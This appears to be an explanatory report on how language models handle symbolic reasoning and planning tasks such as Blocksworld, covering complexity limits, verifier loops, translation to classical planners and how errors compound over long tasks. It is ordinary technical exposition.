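# Limits of language models on symbolic reasoning and planning, and what they mean for generalising reliability results

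## What symbolic reasoning, planning and reliability mean

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it. Since about 2022, researchers have tested them heavily on symbolic reasoning, which means deriving an answer by applying explicit rules to symbols, and on planning, which means finding a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Both are well suited to testing because a program can check the answers exactly. The results have been uneven and have changed quickly. Most people who rely on these models use them for things other than puzzles, so they want to know what a good or bad result on one kind of task implies about other kinds, about forecasts of real events, or about real work.

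### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Many tasks can be written as text for a model to continue. In an example from the textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models*, the user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the model answers by predicting the text that follows the question. Developers shape the predictions by adjusting the model's numerical weights over billions or trillions of examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. They don't write in rules for logic or for stacking blocks, so any ability the model has to follow rules comes from that training.

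A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then fits an explanation to that answer. The reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues, and then answers.

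The training behind this can be fairly simple. In the method described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a fixed rule scored them, mainly on whether the final result was correct. Training then made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its answers grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This method needs questions that a program can mark, so the company drew them from mathematics, coding and logic. The AIME score does not show how far the skill extends beyond such questions.

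### Symbolic tasks and planning tasks

A symbolic task is one whose answer follows from explicit rules applied to symbols, whatever the symbols are called. For example, if every A is a B and no B is a C, then no A is a C, whether the letters stand for whales, mammals and fish or for three invented words. Long multiplication is also a symbolic task, but predicting an election is not, because no agreed set of rules yields the answer.

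The answer to a planning task is a plan, which is a sequence of actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write such a task as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state, and G the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ takes a state and an action and gives the resulting state; it is undefined where the rules forbid the action. A plan is executable if the rules allow each action in the state where it is taken, and valid if it is executable and ends in a state in G. Some planning tasks have no valid plan, and the right response is then to report that.

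Ten blocks on a table can form almost 59 million arrangements of stacks, so in practice researchers don't list every state. They use a compact notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file lists the types of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions, and the task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner, which is a conventional search program, can read the two files and look for a plan without a language model.

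### A Blocksworld problem, worked through

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a problem that starts with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. Blue and orange are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have orange on top of red, and the other blocks can end up anywhere.

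The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (and (clear ?ob) (on-table ?ob) (arm-empty))
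  :effect (and (holding ?ob)
               (not (clear ?ob)) (not (on-table ?ob)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

Any block can fill the slot `?ob`. The block must be clear (nothing sits on it) and on the table, and the hand must be empty. After the action, the hand holds the block and these three conditions are no longer true.

Four actions solve the problem:

| Step | Action | What must hold beforehand | What has changed afterwards |
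|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; hand empty | Hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; hand empty |

A validator is a program that does this bookkeeping. It begins with the starting state, checks each action's preconditions against the current state, applies the action's effects, and finally compares the result with the goal. Suppose a model leaves out step 2 and proposes to unstack yellow from orange, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. The proposal reads sensibly and involves the right blocks, but the validator rejects its second action, picking up orange. Orange is clear and on the table,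 but the hand still holds yellow, which violates the precondition that the hand be empty. VAL, the validator that the PlanBench team used, can also work out how the state would have to change for the failed precondition to hold, according to its documentation, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

A plan can follow every rule and still be invalid because it doesn't reach the goal, as when someone stops after picking up orange. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a system may also reach the goal after taking an illegal action, which a test that checks only the final outcome would count as a success.

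None of this checking depends on the English words. Valmeekam and colleagues also published the same problems with different words for the actions and conditions. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", a clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and the empty hand becomes "harmony". The two versions are identical for a classical planner, but they may not be for a language model, whose training text contains a great deal about blocks and hands and nothing about attacking an object that has province. Comparing a model's scores on the two versions is therefore a way to test whether its success depends on familiar words.

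### Any valid plan, or a shortest one

OpenAI's GPT-4 solved this problem in six actions, although four were enough. After putting yellow on the table, it unstacked red from blue, put red on the table, and then stacked orange on red. The plan is valid but not a shortest plan, because red did not need to be moved.

A plan with two wasted actions can be much easier to find than a shortest plan. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, showed that it is easy to find some plan in Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. With m blocks, this takes at most 2m moves (counting lifting a block and setting it down as one move), and the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method does it quickly in every case.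 When blocks are in each other's way, some block has to go to the table temporarily. A good choice of block may free several others at once, and finding the best set of choices can mean comparing very many combinations.

GPT-4's six actions are the ones the easy recipe gives for this problem, but one plan cannot show whether the model followed the recipe. Corrêa and colleagues read the chains of thought of a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that it often used this strategy in Blocksworld. A high score for valid Blocksworld plans is therefore good evidence that a model can keep track of a changing state over many steps, but much weaker evidence that it can search among competing options, because the recipe needs no search.

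The distinction also matters when reading work from 2022 to 2024, when the common view was that language models cannot plan. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) put its average at about 12% across a suite of problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners. Results from newer reasoning models partly contradict that view. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the best of these models rivalled leading classical planners at finding any valid plan, though replacing names with meaningless ones still lowered the models' scores, and classical planners remain decisively better at finding the shortest plans.

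### Accuracy, reliability and transfer

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right, averaged over a test. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system performs. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ widely in reliability. For example, two systems might both score 80% on a hundred tasks, but the first solves the same eighty every time, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task at every attempt. If a user runs each task five times, the first system gets eighty tasks right on all five runs, and the second gets about thirty-three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The first system's user can also learn which twenty tasks not to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also counts the severity of failures as part of reliability, and stresses that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable.

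Any such measurement covers particular tasks. A task family is a set of tasks that share rules or structure but differ in their details. Blocksworld problems are one family, and PlanBench's Logistics problems, in which trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities, are another. Transfer is the extent to which a result measured on one task family holds on another.

Suppose a system is reliable on task family A. The rest of this report is about what we can conclude from that about its reliability on task family B, or in the world outside any test.

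An average benchmark score is a poor basis for predicting a model's performance on other tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME problems. That score is not enough to make an informed estimate of whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even if the problem is known to be very easy or very hard, and it extrapolates poorly even to other mathematics tests. They propose rating a system's level on each of several abilities and the level of each ability that a task demands. A system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

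The same numbers show how a good score can mislead. Suppose every task in family A demands (0, 1, 4, 0). Systems with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and (1, 5, 4, 2) both pass them all. But if every task in family B demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the first system fails them and the second passes. Testing on A cannot distinguish the two systems, because A requires only level 1 of the second ability and B requires level 4. More tasks from A would make the estimate for A more precise but would not improve the prediction for B.

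Real abilities are less tidy than this. Researchers have to infer them from test results, and "planning" may not be a single ability. The logic still explains why a limit on reasoning matters beyond Blocksworld. If a model can pass Blocksworld by following a recipe, its score there is little help in predicting how well it will schedule a hospital's operating theatres, where operations compete for surgeons, rooms and equipment, and an early choice can rule out a better one later.

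Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. If a model fails a thousand-step puzzle because it miscopies one line, it would be wrong to conclude that it cannot plan, and the same weakness may hardly affect a three-step task. Before generalising a result from one setting to another, researchers need to find out what the success or failure depended on. It may have depended on where the computation took place, how errors built up from step to step, how familiar the wording was, or how much searching the task required.

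## Computation inside the model, in written reasoning and in outside tools

A language model can work through a symbolic or planning task internally as it computes a single token, in the chain of thought it writes, or by calling another program. Each method has its own limits, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. A model that multiplies long numbers correctly with a calculator may make mistakes without one.

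### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from earlier positions, and it processes all positions at the same time. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer text adds more parallel work but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps.

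In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in a class of problems called TC0, provided that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, as they do in real models. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. The depth of these circuits must stay constant as the input gets longer, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Such circuits can multiply two long numbers, but many problems seem to need more depth.

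Suppose a prompt lists a few thousand one-way flights and asks whether a traveller can get from Accra to Zagreb. The obvious method follows flights outward from Accra one leg at a time, so a route of 500 legs takes 500 steps. Working in parallel is much faster. The first round joins single flights into two-leg trips, the second joins those into four-leg trips, and nine rounds cover any route of up to 512 legs. But the number of rounds still grows with the route, and no known method works for maps of every size with a fixed number of rounds and a reasonable number of gates. Computer scientists call this problem graph connectivity, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses it as an example of a question that a transformer probably cannot answer in a single pass. The argument rests on the widely accepted but unproved conjecture that TC0 does not contain such problems.

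The example also shows that the theorem has little bearing on inputs of ordinary size. Large models have dozens of layers, and nine rounds might well fit into them. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise note that their bounds apply to sufficiently long inputs and that a transformer may solve small cases easily. Their theorem also does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as it does when writing a chain of thought.

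### What written steps add

A model reads its own output, so it can write down an intermediate result, such as the airports reached so far, and continue from it in later passes. Each new token adds a pass that can build on the earlier ones, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the number of tokens.

How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave the following answers for an input of n tokens:

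| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best; one-way connectivity probably remains out of reach |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| About n² | One-way connectivity, as in the flight example |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

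A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed number of possible states that reads symbols one by one and changes state after each. Such a machine can check a Blocksworld plan for four blocks, because the blocks and the hand can be in only a limited number of states. One written line per action is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the more general result by showing that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar theorem, that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In its experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as working out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements. The improvement was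 largest in models with few layers.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The proofs also assume a slightly idealised transformer. The number of steps can also become large. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million, about as many tokens as GPT-4.1 could hold at once.

### How hard planning is

Planning resembles the flight problem, with states in place of airports and actions in place of flights, but the task description doesn't list every state and the transitions between them. A PDDL task with 30 true-or-false facts has over a billion possible states, and each additional fact doubles the number.

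*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. A program can stay within this memory limit by repeatedly halving the problem. To check whether a plan of up to a million steps leads from state A to state B, it can try every state as a halfway point and run the same check on each half, then on each quarter, and so on. It needs to store only about 20 states at a time, but the running time is extremely long.

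Plans can also be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a pile of discs between pegs, requires 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs.

Bylander showed that planning stays PSPACE-complete even when actions are simple, with at most two preconditions and two effects each. The problem becomes easier if actions can only make facts true, since a plan then needs no more steps than there are facts, but it is still NP-complete. A computer can always solve the problem quickly if each action has only one effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified Blocksworld meets these conditions.

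Unless P = PSPACE, no transformer can solve every planning task with a chain of thought of polynomial length. The same limit applies to every polynomial-time program, yet classical planners do very well in practice. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave the planner Fast Downward 93 competition problems from five domains, with ten minutes for each. It solved all but two. The best of nine language models, from 2024 and early 2025, solved 63.4% from the same PDDL files. PSPACE-completeness cannot explain that difference, because it applies to Fast Downward as well. It describes the worst case, and most competition problems are much easier. Bylander had noted that heuristic methods may solve most instances efficiently even when no method can do so for all of them.

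### From complexity bounds to reliability

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that computational limits prevent language models from correctly carrying out tasks beyond a certain complexity. They argue that the same is true of agents, which are systems that use a model to act with little or no supervision. "There is no way they can be reliable," Vishal Sikka told Wired, as Futurism reported.

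The Sikkas base their argument on the number of operations a model performs. A transformer that reads N tokens, and represents each one as a list of d numbers, performs roughly N²·d operations whatever the tokens mean. The Sikkas ran a small Llama model on prompts of 17 tokens and counted 109,243,372,873 operations every time, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation. They conclude that on tasks that need more than N²·d operations, the model must give a wrong answer or be right by accident. Their theorem applies to tasks that take n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They also argue that a second agent cannot check the first one's work on such a task, since it has the same limit.

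The operation count does not support so low a threshold. One of the paper's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. For two 100 × 100 matrices, that is a million steps. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 entries, so N is at least about 20,000 and the model's operation count, N²·d, is at least 400 million times d. Depth is a better basis for a limit than the total number of operations, but the theorem about depth applies only to sufficiently long inputs.

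N²·d also covers only the computation needed to produce one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers does that computation 10,000 times. The Sikkas doubt that this helps reasoning models, partly because each step is still subject to the same limit. That objection fails because the 2023 theorem shows that a transformer's written steps add up, just as the simple steps of a computer's processor do. The strongest part of their case is that models can write far fewer tokens than many complex tasks would need. This is a real constraint, but it depends on the token limit, which developers can raise, and on how many steps a particular task takes.

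The example given for checking is a salesperson who must visit 20 cities by the shortest route. The crudest method, comparing a proposed route with all the others, would mean examining about 10¹⁷ routes, but a standard method that builds up the best partial routes and reuses them needs roughly 400 million steps. The hard part is confirming that a route is the shortest. Checking that it visits every city and is shorter than a given length is easy, just as a validator can check a plan in one run through its actions without knowing whether a shorter plan exists.

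Complexity bounds also do little to explain failures on easy tasks. A fast procedure solves every Blocksworld problem, yet GPT-4 solved only about a third of those in PlanBench, so something other than computational complexity must have caused most of its failures. The bounds are more useful for judging whether results will hold on larger problems. If the work a task family requires grows very quickly with problem size, good results on small problems are weak evidence about large ones, because at some size the task will require more steps than the model can carry out.

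The Sikkas briefly accept in their paper that a larger system can do more than the model inside it, and Vishal Sikka told Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". This matters in practice because most agents already have such components. Engineers call the software around a model, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, a scaffold. Worst-case problems remain hard for outside programs too, but these programs carry out exact steps with far less computation than a transformer. A validator needs a few comparisons to check one Blocksworld action, whereas the small Llama model used 109 billion operations to process one sentence.

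### Generating and checking

The simplest way to use an outside program is to let the model guess and have the program check. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University set out a general design for this, called LLM-Modulo, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. It works as a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. If a checker needs the plan in a special format, the model converts it.
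3. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics test correctness. For a PDDL plan this can be the validator VAL, and for a holiday it can be a program that compares the total cost with the budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and they may be language models themselves.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The criticism can be as brief as "try again" or can list every error.

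People help write the rules that the critics apply and help clarify the user's request, but they do not take part in the loop.

The design guarantees that any plan it returns obeys the critics' rules, but it may not return one, because the critics can only select from the model's proposals. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, models of that period solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems. They solved only about 10% in the version of Blocksworld with misleading words for the actions, because they rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

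Even the 82% is lower than one might expect. GPT-4 solves about one in three problems on a single attempt. If each attempt independently had a one-in-three chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of the problems without any feedback. Repeated attempts correct random slips much better than persistent misunderstandings, and the shortfall suggests that the attempts were far from independent and that the model kept failing on the same problems.

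Stronger models show the same pattern with higher scores. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, allowed up to five rounds of correction. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 99.1% to 100% on Blocksworld and from 43.3% to 65.5% on the version with changed names. The older GPT-4o rose from 35.5% to 69.5% and from 0% to 3.8% on the same two tests. A good verifier can also make up for a weaker model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that smaller, cheaper models in a loop with a verifier matched or beat o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in some domains.

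However, the checker has to be accurate. Kambhampati's group had GPT-4 check its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, in which neighbouring points must have different colours. It did worse than when it just gave its first answer. It failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

### Handing the problem to a planner

Another approach leaves the search to a classical planner. In *LLM+P* (2023), the model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, a planner solves the PDDL task, and the system translates the plan back into ordinary language. The model doesn't have to track the state or search for a plan. If the planner guarantees shortest plans, the result is a shortest plan, but only for the problem as written in the PDDL files.

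In the Blocksworld problem with four blocks, the goal was to have orange on top of red. Suppose the model swaps the two and writes the goal as `(on red orange)`, which means red on top of orange. The planner will return a correct plan for that goal: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, unstack red from blue, stack red on orange. The validator will accept all four actions and confirm that the plan reaches the goal as written. The user will get the wrong tower, and neither program can detect the mistake because neither has access to the user's original request.

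Such mistakes were once very common. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's PDDL by comparing it with a correct version, allowing for differences in wording that do not change the task. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Counting every solvable file as a success would have overstated the system's accuracy almost fourfold.

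Newer systems do much better. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, gave a model tools to write PDDL, test it and revise it. The model also had to work out the preconditions and effects of each action from a general description, which is harder than translating a single problem. Laule and colleagues then executed the resulting plans in a separate simulation of the real task, so a plan that was valid only for a wrong translation would fail. These are the results for 106 problems with the model DeepSeek v4 Flash:

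| System | Solved the task | Plan failed when executed | No plan found | Invalid PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| PDDLCoder without feedback on its plans | 73 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translation system | 48 | 19 | 5 | 34 |
| The model planning directly, with chain of thought | 79 | 27 | – | – |

The earlier system did much worse than the model on its own, so translation does not always improve results. PDDLCoder's advantage was clearest on large problems. It solved even the largest, while direct planning with chain of thought produced no working plan for problems with more than 100 objects. Direct planning did slightly better on a puzzle about moving rings between pegs.

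Most of PDDLCoder's remaining errors were plans that failed only when executed. In the ring puzzle, models often left out the unstated rule that a ring cannot move while another ring lies on top of it. (One or two of the nine failures may have come from a final step in which a model rewrites the plan for the simulation, since that step spoiled about 2% of correct plans in a separate test.) Feedback from a language model that compared the plan with the original description prevented many such errors. The method failed with weaker models, and Llama 4 Scout solved none of the 106 problems.

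Outside a test there is usually no simulation of the real task, so a language model may be the only automatic check on a translation. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, examined 24 verdicts from such a critic, based on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 translations that the critic accepted misstated the task, and eight of the 12 that it rejected were faithful. On tasks involving time and numerical quantities, 73% of the translations in their better set-up passed every automatic check, including the critic, but only 7% matched the reference version. The comparison is strict, so many of the others may have been acceptable, but the automatic checks could not show which. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the same general pattern.

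Ordinary requests are also difficult because they are often ambiguous. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested current models on informal goals for testing video games and found that they were usually correct. Some of the failures came from ambiguous language. When a request has two reasonable readings, a checker cannot determine which one the user meant, so the system has to ask the user.

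### Running code

Code execution is the most common form of outside help. The model writes a short program, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. This works for many tasks that do not fit into PDDL. Four blocks can form only 73 arrangements, so a program that tries them all is guaranteed to find a shortest plan. Ten blocks can form 59 million, which an ordinary computer can still handle. Twenty blocks can form more than 10²⁰, so the program needs a method that avoids trying every arrangement.

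Running code removes slips in arithmetic and copying, and it helps models keep track of changing states. The model also doesn't have to write out every step, since a program of a few lines can list the roughly one million moves for 20 Hanoi discs. But the computer will run a wrong program too, and models sometimes write programs that are supposed to list every possibility but miss some. A program that solves a slightly different problem is harder to catch than one that crashes, because its output looks just like a correct result.

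| Arrangement | Errors it removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes, validator checks | Illegal actions and missed goals in the plans it returns | No plan at all; wrong rules in the validator |
| Model translates, classical planner solves | Mistakes in search and in tracking the state | Wrong translation; problems too large for the planner |
| Model writes code, computer runs it | Slips in calculation and copying | Wrong program; misunderstood question |

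A model fails in different ways when it computes internally, reasons in writing or uses outside tools, so a score describes the model together with its scaffold. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, changing the scaffold can change the score considerably even with the same model.

### Computer-checked proofs

The most impressive results of combining a model with a checker are the mathematical proofs of 2026. Earlier systems such as FunSearch and AlphaGeometry had already paired a language model with a program that tested its suggestions. Many of the newer proofs use Lean, a language in which people or models can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding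 AI reported that he had found it with the company's model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

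Readers can trust this proof without reading its 17 million lines if they trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. That statement takes only a few lines, and many mathematicians know exactly what it should be, so a wrong translation, the most persistent problem with PDDL, had little chance of going unnoticed. But a company that describes a new delivery problem every morning needs a new translation each time and has no community of experts to inspect it.

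The proofs show that a model with a checker can produce extremely long, exact arguments, including some that mathematicians had sought for more than a century. They also show that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, contrary to the Sikkas' general pessimism about verification. But they do not show how often the model is right without a checker, because the checker discards every failed attempt, and there may be many. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026).

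Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in every 10,000 attempts. Given enough attempts and a checker such as Lean to reject the bad ones, it will eventually deliver a correct proof, but someone who accepts its first attempt unchecked will almost always get a wrong one. The published proof would look the same if the system succeeded on half its attempts, so readers can't infer the success rate from it. Election forecasts have no equivalent checker to reject bad attempts before anyone relies on them. To predict how well a model will forecast, we would need to know its error rate on unchecked answers, which a list of proved theorems doesn't include.

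## How errors grow over long sequences of steps

When nobody checks a model's work, the model has to get every step right, so the risk of failure grows with the length of the task. A short calculation shows how fast the risk grows and gives a rough way to predict results on long tasks from results on short ones. Real models depart from the calculation's assumptions, so they sometimes do better or worse than predicted.

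### The basic calculation

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

We can also ask how long a task the model can complete with a chosen probability s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

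n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step and even odds of success, this is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this number the horizon length. It depends heavily on both the accuracy per step and the success rate that the user needs:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 95% success | Steps at 99% success |
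|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress seem to stall when it hasn't. But the table also shows that a model with even odds of completing 693 steps can complete only about ten with 99% reliability.

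The same calculation works on test scores, without knowing p. If a model scores 95% on 10-step tasks, a 200-step task is like 20 of those in a row, so the predicted score is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to time in a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a skilled person would need for the task. Every agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Ord found that the idea roughly fitted measurements by METR, an organisation that times people on tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a half-life of one hour is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

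### Where the assumptions fail

The 36% prediction depends on what caused the failures on the short tasks. Suppose a model misreads the rules in 5% of tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest. It will score 95% on both 10-step and 200-step tasks, because a longer task gives it no extra chance to misread the rules. A model that slips at random could also score 95% on 10-step tasks, so telling the two apart requires testing at several lengths. If errors accumulate, the score should fall to about 90% at 20 steps and 81% at 40.

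Models can notice and repair their mistakes. If a model slips on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten slips in time, the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Some tasks also tolerate certain mistakes. In Blocksworld, for example, a needless move does not make a plan invalid.

The calculation is too optimistic if the error rate rises as the work goes on. The rate could rise because relevant information becomes harder to find as the text gets longer, or because earlier mistakes lead to later ones.

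### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that measures this without requiring any planning, because the user chooses each step and the model only carries it out. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −28.

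All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that, much higher than the model's error rate on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen over the run.

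To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the record had no errors, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 with an error-free record, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

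Self-conditioning only begins after the first mistake, so it doesn't affect the chance of completing a task that a single mistake ruins. It matters a great deal when mistakes can be repaired. A person who finds an error halfway through a spreadsheet can usually correct it and carry on as before, but a model that has made several errors may be less likely to get the next entry right.

Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. When Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results and not just plausible continuations. It may also be because the software removes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The researchers observed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history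 also helped models that don't reason in writing. Asking them to check their own answers helped less.

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and asked for the final sum. They measured the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models they tested managed no more than about six words. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5 made roughly one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. However, the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum, so a model can add them in small groups and combine the results. The figure of 2,176 therefore may not hold for tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

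### A million steps by voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million dependent steps, without an error. If mistakes were not corrected along the way, a model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving it.

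Their scaffold prompted the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the strategy to follow, the current position and the previous move, but not the rest of the history, which left little room for self-conditioning. The scaffold repeated each prompt until one answer was ahead of the others by a fixed number of votes. It also discarded badly formatted or unusually long answers, since these were more likely to be wrong.

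Voting sharply reduces random errors. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, and an answer wins when it is three votes ahead. A wrong answer then wins about once in a million moves, so a run of about a million moves succeeds about a third of the time. If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the same run almost always succeeds.

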